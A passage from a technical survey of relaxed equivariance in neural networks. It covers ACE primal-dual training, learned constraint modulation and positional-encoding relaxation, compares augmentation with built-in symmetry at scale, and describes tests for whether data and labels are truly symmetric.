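The researchers tested the penalties by training networks to recognise objects in ModelNet40, a collection of 12,311 three-dimensional shapes in 40 classes, each given as a cloud of 300 points. Without the penalties, accuracy dropped considerably when the researchers deleted the branches. Removing only the penalty on non-equivariance also lowered accuracy, because the branches could then learn features that the equivariant part never acquired. Keeping the coefficient at a constant low value worked less well than following the schedule.

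The full method improved small networks most. Equiformer, the transformer for molecules, improved only slightly when trained on 950 configurations of each molecule. Its energy error fell from 5.3 to 5.2 thousandths of an electronvolt for aspirin and from 4.5 to 4.1 for salicylic acid, and did not change for benzene. On a task with moving charged particles, the method also made the results depend less on the random starting weights.

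Elhag, Rusch and colleagues (2024), in *Relaxed Equivariance via Multitask Learning*, use no equivariant layers. Their method, REMUL, trains an unconstrained network with a weighted penalty on violations of equivariance, and adjusts the weights on the loss and the penalty during training. They report accuracy competitive with equivariant networks, with predictions 10 times faster and training 2.5 times faster. But because the network has no equivariant part, it can't be made exactly equivariant by deleting a branch after training. Manolache and colleagues point out that the method guarantees neither exact equivariance nor any particular level of violation.

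### Letting multipliers set the schedule

Manolache and colleagues replace the hand-made schedule with primal-dual training. Their method, Adaptive Constrained Equivariance (ACE), minimises the risk subject to a_i = 0 for every layer. Every a_i starts at 1 and every multiplier λ_i at 0. Each round then has four steps:

1. Compute the ordinary loss on the training data.
2. Move the network's weights one gradient step downhill on that loss.
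3. Update each coefficient: a_i ← a_i − step·(slope of the loss in a_i + λ_i).
4. Update each multiplier: λ_i ← λ_i + step·a_i.

The algorithm needs neither transformed copies of the data nor a measure of violation. Because the constraint is an equality, λ_i can be positive or negative. While a_i stays positive, λ_i grows and pushes a_i down harder. A layer whose branch is still reducing the loss resists this push, so different layers can tighten at different times.

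A loosened version of the two-weight predictor is f(x) = s(x1 + x2) + a(x1 − x2), with least-squares weights of (1.3, 0.7) as before. At a = 0, the slope of the loss with respect to a is −1.2, so λ must settle at 1.2 to keep a at zero. If the least-squares weights were equal, the slope would be zero and λ would return to zero.

By the same reasoning, the multipliers can be used to test whether the data are symmetric. If they are, the gradient of the loss with respect to a_i goes to zero as a_i does. If they are not, the gradient stays nonzero, which Manolache and colleagues say can appear in two ways. Either a_i settles while λ_i stays away from zero, or a_i keeps oscillating as steps 3 and 4 push it in opposite directions. On ModelNet40, the coefficients reached zero within the first third of training, after brief oscillations in the deeper layers. In a network that predicts human movement,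 they oscillated around zero throughout training.

Oscillation is weaker evidence than a settled multiplier, because whether a coefficient oscillates depends on the curvature of the loss and the step sizes as well as on the data. In the two-weight example, the loss curves upwards in a, which damps the swings, so a settles at zero despite the asymmetry. If the loss were nearly a straight line in a, the swings would continue for a long time. The multipliers in the movement network also oscillated near zero, so they were hard to interpret. Even a settled multiplier measures only the asymmetry of the training sample, part of which may be noise.

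### Letting each layer keep some slack

When the data do break the symmetry, ACE has a second version that lets each layer keep some violation. It replaces a_i = 0 with |a_i| ≤ u_i, where the slack u_i is a variable that training also adjusts, and adds ½u_i² to the objective for each layer. Each round then does the following:

1. Update the network's weights as before.
2. Move a_i downhill on the loss, with λ_i pushing it towards zero.
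3. Move the slack towards the multiplier: u_i ← u_i − step·(u_i − λ_i).
4. Update the multiplier: λ_i ← max(0, λ_i + step·(|a_i| − u_i)).

(The pseudocode in the paper has a plus sign in front of the step size in step 3, which would push u_i away from λ_i, and in step 2 it does not reverse the push when a_i is negative. The steps above follow the paper's description.)

If constraining a layer raises the loss a lot, its multiplier grows large, which gives the layer more slack. In the two-weight example, u, λ and a all settle at 0.24, whereas a would be 0.3 without the constraint.

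Because the objective penalizes slack, the best u_i is always exactly |a_i|. The problem therefore has the same solutions as adding the smooth, fixed-weight penalty ½a_i² to the loss. As with other smooth penalties, a_i reaches zero only if the gradient of the loss with respect to a_i is zero there. If the asymmetry of 0.03 in the example were entirely noise, the method would still keep a = 0.024. The slack version suits data that people already believe to be asymmetric, and a network trained with it becomes exactly symmetric only after someone deletes the branches.

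### What a small coefficient guarantees

Under the equality version, the coefficients approach zero but never quite reach it in a finite number of steps. Manolache and colleagues bound both the violation that remains if the branches stay and the change in the output if someone deletes them. Let ā be the largest |a_i| and L the number of layers. Let M limit how much any layer can magnify a difference between two inputs, and let B limit how much a branch or a transformation can magnify its input. The violation for any input x and any transformation is then at most

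2ā·(M + Cā)^(L−1)·L·B²·‖x‖,

where C is the larger of B and 1, and ‖x‖ is the length of the input vector.

For four layers with every a_i = 0.01 and M = B = 1, the bound is about 0.08 per unit of input length. If each layer can double differences, so that M = 2, the bound rises to about 0.65, and with ten such layers it rises to about 107. It grows this fast because it covers the worst case, in which every layer magnifies the error as much as possible. Such layers may magnify the output just as much, so a violation of 0.65 could still be small relative to the output. But for a deep network, the bound is too loose to show that 0.01 is small enough.

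Deleting the branches makes the violation zero but can change the output. For four layers, the corresponding bound on this change is about 0.04 per unit of input length when M = 1 and 0.32 when M = 2. In practice, one can measure the accuracy before and after the deletion.

Both bounds require a limit on the size of the branches, because a large branch can have a large effect even when its coefficient is small. In the two-weight example, a coefficient of 0.01 on a branch that computes 30(x1 − x2) has the same effect as a coefficient of 0.3 on x1 − x2. Gradient descent can drift toward large branches with small coefficients, because enlarging the branch keeps the loss low while the multiplier shrinks the coefficient. ACE's implementation therefore caps the size of the branches.

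### Results of the multiplier method

Manolache and colleagues tested ACE on two kinds of motion. In the N-body task, a network predicts where five particles will be after 1,000 time steps from their positions, velocities and charges. The particles' laws of motion are exactly symmetric under rotation. In the motion-capture task, a network predicts the future movement of a person running or walking. The table gives mean squared errors, in thousandths for N-body and hundredths for motion capture.

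| Training method | N-body | Running | Walking | Exactly symmetric afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict equivariance throughout | 5.6 | 35.3 | 8.5 | yes |
| Hand-made schedule | 4.9 | 33.1 | 7.8 | yes |
| ACE with equality, branches deleted | 3.8 | 35.3 | 7.9 | yes |
| ACE with slack, branches kept | 3.8 | 23.8 | 7.4 | no |

On the N-body task, the exactly symmetric network trained with ACE had 32% lower error than the strict baseline. With 5,000 training examples, it slightly outperformed the strict baseline trained on 9,000. A network that kept its branches and learned from randomly rotated copies of the data also reached an error of 3.8, but it had about six times as many weights and was not exactly symmetric.

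For running, loosening the constraint during training and then deleting the violation didn't reduce the error, but keeping some of the violation cut it by a third. This result is more convincing evidence of broken symmetry than the oscillating coefficients. Gravity makes the vertical direction special, so the relation probably isn't symmetric under every rotation. The early layers deviated most from equivariance, while the later ones stayed nearly equivariant.

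On ModelNet40, the network trained with ACE had 84.0% accuracy after its branches were deleted, compared with 82.2% for strict training. Averaged over classes, its accuracy was 2.8 points higher (79.9% against 77.1%), but the standard deviation between runs was more than 2 points. When the researchers randomly removed up to 85% of each shape's points, strict training failed to converge, while ACE still produced an accurate symmetric network.

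The results on the QM9 molecules suggest that the benefit depends on the architecture. For SchNet, a network whose outputs are invariant to rotation, ACE lowered the error on all twelve properties. For SEGNN, a more flexible equivariant network also used in the N-body task, ACE lowered the error on nine properties and raised it on three, mostly by small amounts.

Some of the N-body gain may come from a weak baseline. In *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation*, Michaeli, Maron and Soudry (2026) trained a strictly equivariant SEGNN in the ACE set-up and obtained an error of 4.13 thousandths instead of 5.6. ACE's 3.8 is only 8% below 4.13. They also trained the network that Manolache and colleagues used on ModelNet40, under a different protocol. The strict version reached 88.3%, and loosening it with the hand-made schedule added only 0.3 points.

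### Learning how loose each layer should be

With ACE, someone still has to choose between the equality version and the slack version. Pertigkiozoglou, Petrache and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Equivariant Constraint Modulation*, published a method in February 2026 that makes this choice for each layer during training. It calculates the coefficients from a running average of a learned score. For a layer's input z and the correct output y, the score is

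r(z, y) − (the mean of r(gz, gy) over a few generators g),

where r is a small neural network. If transforming z and y together does not change how often each pair occurs, the two terms have the same average and cancel. The running average then tends to zero, and so do the coefficients. If the pairs are not symmetric, r can learn to tell them from their transformed versions, and the coefficients can stay positive.

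The method needs only two generators for all rotations in three dimensions, turns of 1.5 radians about two different axes. Pertigkiozoglou and colleagues proved that each coefficient's limit is at most a constant times the distance between the distribution of pairs (z, y) and its average over all rotations. The proof assumes that the network stabilizes as training proceeds, which a shrinking step size encourages. Because the coefficients reach zero only in the limit, the method sets those below 0.01 to exactly zero.

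This guarantee depends on the distribution of inputs as well as on the relation between inputs and outputs. When the researchers rotated ModelNet40 shapes at random, the coefficients went to zero, and accuracy was 80%, compared with 68% for the strict network. When they left the shapes aligned, some coefficients stayed positive, and accuracy reached 90%. This network had learned to rely on the standard orientation, so it may not be as accurate on rotated shapes. Exact invariance from this method requires a symmetric training distribution, which random rotation, for example, can provide.

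On the motion tasks, the method had errors of 3.7 for N-body, 22.6 for running and 6.6 for walking, in the same units as the table. These are slightly lower than the best ACE errors, and getting them did not require choosing between versions of the method. Training took 31% to 45% longer than for the strict networks. The finished networks had no extra weights after training on symmetric data, but on the other tasks they had 39% to 125% more weights than the strict ones.

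### Loosening the input instead of the layers

The extra branches can greatly increase the number of weights during training. In Vector Neurons, a family of equivariant networks for point clouds, each feature is a three-dimensional vector. An equivariant layer uses one weight for each pair of input and output vectors. An unconstrained branch uses nine per pair, because it connects each of the three input coordinates to each of the three output coordinates. A loosened layer includes both, so it has ten times as many weights as a strict one.

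Michaeli and colleagues proposed a cheaper method. They leave every layer equivariant and add a fixed signal to the input, so the network computes

f(x + c·p).

Here p is a positional encoding, a pattern of numbers that identifies each point's place in the list, and c is its strength. Rotating the object changes x but not p, so the network's input is no longer just a rotated version of the original. This breaks the whole network's symmetry, which returns as c falls to zero. In a variant that supplies p alongside x instead of adding it to x, the loosened network can approximate any continuous function, provided that the equivariant network is flexible enough and that no rotation applied to p would leave it unchanged.

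The violation is at most 2c·M^L·‖p‖, with M and L as before. With four layers, c = 0.01 and p of length 1, this bound is 0.02 if M = 1 and 0.32 if M = 2. Unlike ACE's bound, it does not grow with the size of the input.

The table below compares the methods on ModelNet40 using VN-PointNet, a small network from the Vector Neurons family. All three trained networks are exactly symmetric under rotation when tested.

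| Training method | Accuracy | Weights during training | Seconds per pass through the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict equivariance | 67.5% | 1,972,745 | 27.6 |
| Unconstrained branches, hand-made schedule | 74.0% | 8,978,126 | 97.6 |
| Positional encoding added to the input | 79.6% | 1,972,746 | 27.9 |

The one additional weight is a learned scale for the encoding, and it accounts for most of the gain. With a learned scale but no schedule or penalty, accuracy was 79.7% after the researchers removed the encoding, because training had already made the network almost independent of it. With a fixed scale and no schedule, accuracy fell to 4.5% after they removed it. A fixed scale with a linear schedule gave 50.9%, well below strict training, so loosening a network the wrong way can reduce its accuracy.

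How much unconstrained branches slow training depends on the hardware and the software around the network. In the table they make training about 3.5 times slower, whereas in ACE's own measurements they increase training time by 7% to 58% across various networks. Michaeli and colleagues suspect that data loading and other fixed overhead took up much of the time in earlier measurements and hid the slowdown from the branches.

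Positional encodings help stronger networks much less. On the N-body task, they reduced the error from 4.43 to 4.19 thousandths, with standard deviations of about 0.15. The researchers also replaced the branches in ACE with encodings. An encoding at every layer gave an error of 3.95, slightly worse than ACE's original branches. An encoding only at the input gave 4.21, slightly worse than strict training.

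They also measured what happens when the broken symmetry stays in the finished network. A strictly equivariant version of Rapidash, another network for point clouds, scored 83.7% on aligned ModelNet40 shapes, and a version that also received each shape's orientation scored 88.0%. When the researchers rotated the shapes without giving the network the rotation, the strict version still scored 83.6%, but the other fell to 14.8%. A network trained with a temporary encoding scored 84.6% in both tests.

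## When does exact invariance improve accuracy, and when does it harm it?

The ModelNet40 results show that whether invariance improves accuracy depends on the data as well as the network. The gain is easiest to calculate when the symmetry holds for both the input distribution and the true relation between inputs and outputs.

### Averaging when the symmetry is true

Suppose each label is u(X) plus noise, where u is invariant and the noise is independent of X with mean zero. If the inputs are symmetric, splitting a predictor f into its group average f̄ and the remainder h, as before, gives for squared error

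R(f) − R(f̄) = E[h²].

Elesedy and Zaidi proved this for every predictor f, whatever the training method. Averaging removes h, which cannot help predict the label, and leaves the rest unchanged. This supports the common practice of averaging a network's predictions over randomly transformed copies of each test input.

In the two-weight example, let the inputs have mean square 1 and an average product of zero. The fit (1.3, 0.7) then has h = 0.3(x1 − x2) and E[h²] = 0.18. Averaging removes an error of 0.18 if the true weights are (1, 1), but adds the same amount if they are (1.3, 0.7), because the fit was already perfect. More data cannot remove the error in the second case, because every invariant predictor has an error of at least 0.18 there.

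Elesedy and Zaidi also calculated the gain for least-squares regression with d inputs, n examples and noise variance σ². If the inputs are independent normal variables with equal variance, the true weights are invariant and n is greater than d + 1, averaging lowers the expected error by

σ²k/(n − d − 1),

where k is the number of independent weight patterns that average to zero over the group.

With ten inputs, 50 examples and σ² = 1, the ordinary fit has an expected error of 10/39, or 0.256, on top of the noise. If the truth is invariant to every reordering of the inputs, only the mean of the ten weights matters, so k = 9 and averaging removes 0.231 of that error. If the truth is invariant only to changing the sign of one input, k = 1 and averaging removes 0.026. The size of the group has no direct effect. The ten cyclic shifts also give k = 9, so for a linear predictor, averaging over them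 removes as much error as averaging over all 3,628,800 orderings. The gain shrinks as the number of examples grows, and for k = 9 it is only 0.009 with 1,011 examples.

### How much data a symmetry replaces

Requiring invariance during the fit works slightly better here than averaging afterwards. According to Lawrence and colleagues, the expected error is then σ²d₀/(n − d₀ − 1), where d₀ is the number of free weights that remain. With one free weight and 50 examples, this is 1/48, or 0.021. The ordinary fit needs 491 examples to reach the same error, which is roughly d/d₀ = 10 times as many, the ratio of free weights in the two fits.

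A constrained fit can also do worse than an unconstrained one, even when everything is symmetric. The error of an unregularised least-squares fit grows without limit as the number of free weights approaches the number of examples. With 100 examples, 100 invariant features and 1,000 features in total, the constrained fit has exactly as many weights as examples, while the unconstrained fit has far more. This doesn't contradict Elesedy and Zaidi, who compare a predictor with its own average rather than with a separately trained one.

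Theoretical work on some other models predicts that a symmetry group G reduces the data needed by a factor of about |G|, the number of transformations in the group. Adly (2026), in *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, tested this on points in a ring whose labels alternate regularly with the angle, so rotating a point by one period of the pattern never changes its clean label. Adly varied the number of rotations in the group from 1 to 12 and looked for the smallest training set with which at least three of five networks reached 80% accuracy.

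With 12 rotations, an ordinary network needed 6,400 training examples and a network that averages over all the rotations needed 400, a factor of 16. The theory predicts a factor of 12, but the training set sizes doubled at each step, so the measured factor could only be a power of two. In a repeat with new random seeds, the averaging network needed 1,600 examples instead of 400.

The evidence for how the saving grows with group size is even weaker. Adly estimates a growth exponent of 1.28, where 1 would mean the saving is proportional to |G|. The more careful of two confidence intervals runs from −0.63 to 1.72. A repeat with more closely spaced training sets gave −0.82, with an even wider interval.

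Adly also trained networks on all the rotated copies without building in invariance. In the main experiment, when these networks made each prediction from a single input, they never reached 80% accuracy with three or more rotations. Averaging their predictions over all the rotations at test time closed the gap to the invariant network, and the two then had bit-for-bit identical accuracy curves during training.

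This is because the two methods had become the same calculation. Adly's version of augmentation averages the network's outputs over the rotated copies before computing the loss, whereas ordinary augmentation computes a loss for each copy. Adly's version doesn't require the output for any single copy to be correct, which probably explains why single-input predictions were so poor. The experiment therefore shows how much test-time averaging can matter, but provides little evidence about ordinary augmentation.

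### Can augmentation supply the same accuracy?

*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compared an equivariant transformer with an ordinary one on simulated collisions. Each scene contains three to ten rigid objects, and each network predicts where every corner of their surfaces will be one time step later. The physics is exactly symmetric under rotations, reflections and shifts, provided the direction of gravity turns with the scene.

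One experiment compared an ordinary transformer with an equivariant one, using a fixed amount of computation and varying the amount of distinct training data by a factor of 100,000. Without augmentation, the ordinary transformer fell further behind as the data shrank. With augmentation, it matched the equivariant transformer on small datasets, where training repeated the same scenes thousands of times and could show them in a new orientation each time. When there was enough data that each scene appeared only once, augmentation made no difference and the equivariant transformer stayed ahead.

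Augmentation can be more accurate than exact equivariance even with little data, where built-in symmetry is usually expected to matter most. Gerhartz and colleagues trained the same network on varying fractions of the QM9 dataset, once with exact equivariance through local coordinate axes and once with random rotations as augmentation, to predict the size of a molecule's dipole moment and the energy of its lowest empty electron level. The equivariant version improved faster as data were added, but the augmented version sometimes had lower error on the smallest training sets.

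The constraint has a clearer advantage in image classification. In *GC-LIF*, a study of spiking networks, Luu, Luu and Thang (2026) trained two kinds of baseline with similar numbers of weights, ordinary convolutional networks and networks with built-in invariance to quarter turns. The table gives accuracies in percent, and "All turns" is the average over the four orientations of the test images.

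| Dataset | Ordinary, upright test | Ordinary, all turns | Ordinary with augmentation, all turns | Invariant, any turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2 | 43.2 | 96.3 | 97.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 91.1 | 34.5 | 87.7 | 91.4 |
| KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 93.9 | 35.3 | 79.6 | 91.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.9 | 46.7 | 73.0 | 79.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 49.5 | 30.3 | 42.4 | 47.2 |

Rotation invariance lowered accuracy by at most 2.3 points on upright images, where it isn't needed. On rotated images, the ordinary network lost between 19 and 59 points without augmentation. Augmentation recovered much of this loss, but the invariant network was still 1.5 to 12 points ahead. The two networks' confidence intervals, each from four runs, don't overlap on Fashion-MNIST, KMNIST and CIFAR-10. These networks were small and trained for 100 passes over the data, so larger networks or longer training might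 narrow the gap.

Adding invariance to reflections raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 79.8% to 83.7%. Mirroring an everyday photograph leaves its label unchanged and produces a natural-looking image, so the distribution of inputs is also nearly symmetric. On MNIST, where a mirrored digit is not a normal digit, average accuracy fell from 97.9% to 96.6%, although that difference is within the uncertainty.

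Built-in symmetry and augmentation can also work together. Networks designed for rotations by 45 degrees are only approximately invariant on a grid of pixels. On KMNIST, one such network by Luu and colleagues scored 56.1% over all eight orientations after training on upright images, and 92.1% after training on rotated ones.

### The dispute over scale

Data and computing power keep growing, and some researchers expect large networks to learn symmetries well enough without help. Brehmer and colleagues tested this with training budgets from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. At each budget they tried several combinations of network size and training length, then fitted curves to the results. The lowest error for a budget of C operations was about

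1.03/C^0.268 for the ordinary transformer and 0.14/C^0.236 for the equivariant one.

The equivariant transformer had about half the error of the ordinary transformer at every compute budget. According to the first formula, the ordinary transformer would need about 13 times as much computation to match it.

The gap may not last indefinitely. The formulas give an error ratio of 2.3 at the smallest budget and 1.8 at the largest, and the two curves would meet near 10²⁷ operations. That is a very long extrapolation, to about a hundred times the budget of the largest language models in 2024. The uncertainty ranges of the two exponents also overlap, so the ratio may be constant.

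Comparing networks by operation count rather than training time also favours the equivariant transformer. Brehmer and colleagues report that training times could differ by up to a factor of ten between two networks with the same operation count, and that their equivariant code used the hardware less efficiently. A tenfold difference would cancel most of a 13-fold saving. They expect better code to narrow the gap, but ordinary transformers may remain easier to run at full speed.

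In a comparison on turbulent flow, equivariance had an advantage only in smaller networks. Simulations of turbulence are usually too coarse to include the smallest eddies, so they need a separate model of how those eddies affect the rest of the flow. McConkey, Balla and colleagues (2026), in *Rotational equivariance and locality in data-driven subgrid-scale closures*, trained convolutional networks to model this effect. One type was equivariant to the 24 rotations of a cube, and the other learned from rotated copies of the training data.

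The equivariant networks had lower error than the ordinary ones up to about 600,000 weights, and higher error above that. Near the channel wall, an equivariant network with 46,872 weights had a correlation of 0.760 with the true stress, against 0.700 for an ordinary network with 95,429. It also did better on a part of the flow it had not trained on, with 0.857 against 0.798. McConkey and colleagues argue that small networks are the relevant case, because a simulation has to run the model at every point of its grid.

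When McConkey and colleagues instead compared networks with the same running time, the ordinary ones had lower error. The equivariant networks ran on less optimised research code, which accounts for some of the difference. Each network was trained only once, so the exact crossover point is uncertain. In a second pair of models, which took input from only a single point in the flow, equivariance did not help (0.517 against 0.533). Those models seem to have lacked necessary information, which a symmetry cannot supply.

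Some of the disagreement comes from what each comparison holds equal. An equivariant layer uses each weight many times. In the collision study, the equivariant transformer performed about 61 operations per weight for each piece of input, compared with 6 for the ordinary one. Comparing networks with the same number of weights therefore gives the equivariant one about ten times as much computation. Using the same size and training length for both can also skew the comparison, because the two networks should use additional computation differently. According to the fitted curves, if the compute budget grows tenfold, the ordinary transformer should have twice as many weights, with most of the increase going into longer training. The equivariant transformer should have almost five times as many weights and train for only twice as long.

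Some prominent systems have dropped the constraint. Brehmer and colleagues mention AlphaFold 3 and a model that generates the three-dimensional shapes of molecules, whose developers found no benefit from equivariant architectures and used augmentation instead. Huang and colleagues cite a study of images on a sphere in which large networks with enough augmentation matched equivariant ones. They also cite a report that removing built-in rotational symmetry makes models much easier to scale.

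These successes show that a system can do very well without exact equivariance, but not how well an equivariant system would have done with the same data, hardware and engineering effort. The collision study controls these factors better, but it covers one simulated task and one pair of architectures, at budgets far below those of the largest models. Both of its transformers, including the "ordinary" one, were also exactly equivariant to reordering the pieces of the scene.

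### When the relation is only partly symmetric

Imposing a slightly wrong symmetry can still improve accuracy when data are scarce. Suppose the true weights in the two-weight example are 1 + δ and 1 − δ, the inputs are independent standard normal variables and the noise variance is 1. An ordinary fit to n examples has an expected error of 1/(n − 3) from estimating the difference between the weights. Averaging replaces this with a fixed error of 2δ², so it is better only up to 8 examples when δ = 0.3, but up to 558 when δ = 0.03.

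An approximately invariant predictor can beat both. Multiply the estimated difference by a factor c, where c = 0 is exact invariance and c = 1 is the ordinary fit. The expected error becomes

2δ²(1 − c)² + c²/(n − 3).

With δ = 0.3 and 8 examples, this is 0.18 for c = 0, 0.20 for c = 1 and 0.095 for c = 0.47. With 103 examples, the best c is 0.95. Choosing c trades approximation against generalisation, because a stricter constraint rules out more of the true relation and a looser one lets the predictor fit more noise. The amount of violation that gives the lowest error therefore depends on the amount of data as well as on the task. Since δ is unknown in practice, people have to choose c, or the tolerance that plays the same role in a neural network, by testing on held-out data.

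Sometimes a symmetry is exact only for a smaller group of transformations. The equations of fluid flow are symmetric under every rotation, but a simulation on a cubic grid is symmetric only under the 24 rotations that map the grid to itself. McConkey and colleagues built only those 24 rotations into their model.

Building in the wrong group can eliminate the benefit. Adly gave one set of networks the right number of rotations but spaced them at 0.7 times the correct angle. As the group got larger, the amount of data these networks needed grew faster than it did for correctly built networks, and the confidence interval for the difference clearly excludes zero. Adly also describes the wrong group as worse than no constraint, but the evidence is a single estimate of −0.77 with an interval that includes zero (−1.93 to 1.48).

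Particle collisions obey Lorentz symmetry, which covers rotations and changes in the observer's speed, but detectors break this symmetry because they have a fixed position and miss some particles. *Softly Induced Functional Simplicity* (Glowacki, 2026) trained a transformer to tell two kinds of particle jet apart, with and without a small penalty for changes in its output under these transformations. The penalty barely affected accuracy on jets like those in the training data (94.0% with it and 94.2% without).

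It helped somewhat on jets from particles not used in training. When Z bosons replaced the W bosons from training, accuracy rose from 76.6% to 78.4%, which is within the variation between runs. For jets from top quarks, a ranking score on which guessing gives 0.5 rose from 0.42 to 0.53. This improvement was consistent, but the classifier remained almost useless on those jets. Glowacki did not train an exactly invariant network, so the experiment doesn't show whether one would have done worse.

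### When the orientation of an input carries information

Exact invariance can also reduce accuracy even when the transformation never changes the correct label. If chairs in a dataset always stand upright and aeroplanes always point the same way, orientation is a clue to the category, and a rotation-invariant classifier cannot use it.

Lawrence and colleagues measured this on several datasets. The table shows results on test data in its original orientation. The dipole moments are from QM7b, a collection of 7,211 small molecules, and their errors are in thousandths of an atomic unit.

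| Training method | MNIST accuracy | ModelNet40 accuracy | QM7b dipole error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, original data | 98.8% | 78.1% | 100 |
| Ordinary network, randomly rotated data | 97.6% | 62.0% | 52 |
| Built-in symmetry | 98.0% | 60.1% | 41 |

On ModelNet40, random rotation during training lowered accuracy by 16 points. But the more accurate network depends on the standard orientation, and its accuracy was 16.9% on rotated test shapes. It is the better choice only if the shapes it is used on will have the same alignment.

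Augmentation had the opposite effect on the QM7b molecules, almost halving the error on unrotated test molecules. This dataset is also strongly aligned, and a small network distinguished original molecules from randomly rotated ones with 89.7% accuracy. Alignment alone therefore doesn't make invariance or equivariance harmful.

One explanation for the gain is that the alignment of the molecules carries little information about the quantities people want to predict. When Lawrence and colleagues turned each QM7b molecule so that its dipole moment pointed along a fixed axis, the ordinary network beat the equivariant one. Another explanation is that networks for molecules build their predictions from small groups of atoms. Whole QM9 molecules are easy to tell from rotated copies (98.3%), but small neighbourhoods of atoms are not (65.9%). The same chemical group occurs in many orientations, so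 a network that recognises it in all of them can learn from more examples. Lawrence and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, since they did not test whether it causes the gain.

Order can carry information in the same way. A crystal written as text for a language model has to list its atoms in some order. The order has no physical meaning, but earlier researchers found that shuffling it during training made the model worse at generating new crystals. Lawrence and colleagues trained a classifier that could tell shuffled lists from original ones 95% of the time, so the dataset evidently follows a convention that helps the model.

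Lawrence and colleagues also proved that augmentation can hurt regression with more features than examples, even when the true relation is invariant. This happens when a few non-invariant features are strongly correlated with invariant ones. An ordinary fit can use both kinds, but augmentation makes the non-invariant ones useless, so the estimate becomes noisier.

The guarantee for averaging can also fail when the inputs are asymmetric. Suppose the true weights are (1, 1), so the relation is exactly symmetric, but x1 has mean square 16 and x2 has mean square 1. The data determine w1 much more precisely than w2, because x1 varies more. Averaging the two fitted weights transfers some of the larger error in w2 to w1, where the large values of x1 magnify it. With 23 examples and noise variance 1, averaging raises the expected error of the ordinary fit from 0.10 to 0.23, while requiring equal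 weights during the fit lowers it to 0.05.

### How to test for each kind of asymmetry

The input distribution is the first thing to check, because it determines which other tests are valid. The classifier test of Lawrence and colleagues can check it without labels by trying to distinguish original inputs from transformed ones. An accuracy near 50% suggests that the inputs have no preferred orientation, but a weak classifier or a small dataset can also produce this result, so it is worth running the test on a deliberately aligned copy of the data to confirm that it can detect alignment.

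If the inputs look symmetric, averaging a trained predictor gives a test of the relation. Let h* be the non-invariant part of the true relation. For squared error,

R(f) − R(f̄) = E[h²] − 2E[h·h*].

One can calculate E[h²] from the predictions alone and estimate the left-hand side on held-out examples. If averaging lowers the error by the full E[h²], there is no evidence that the asymmetry in f is real. In the two-weight example with a fitted d of 0.3, averaging lowers the error by 0.18 if the true d is 0, leaves it unchanged if the true d is 0.15, and raises it by 0.18 if the true d is 0.3. Training examples are unsuitable for this test because f has fitted their noise. Multipliers that settle at nonzero values in a loosened network are another sign of asymmetry.

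If the inputs are clearly aligned, the next step is to test whether their orientation predicts the labels. Lawrence and colleagues pass each input through a randomly initialised equivariant network, which reduces it to an orientation. A second network predicts the label from the orientation alone. They repeat this with randomly rotated inputs, whose orientations carry no information, and compare the two results.

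On ModelNet40, orientation alone gave 12.5% accuracy, compared with 8.9% after random rotation. For the dipole moments that Lawrence and colleagues had aligned with an axis, the error was about 3.5 times larger after rotation, but for the original QM7b dipoles and three properties of QM9 molecules, it was only 2% to 5% larger. The measure was high where invariance or equivariance hurt and low where it helped, but Lawrence and colleagues have not established a threshold that separates the two cases.

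Perfectly aligned data contain no transformed inputs, so they cannot be used to test whether the relation between inputs and labels is symmetric. Establishing this requires outside knowledge, such as a physical law, or labels for some transformed inputs. The final comparison between an invariant and an ordinary predictor should use inputs in the orientations the system will encounter in practice. On ModelNet40, the ordinary network is 18 points more accurate than the invariant one when the shapes are aligned, but 43 points less accurate when they are randomly rotated.
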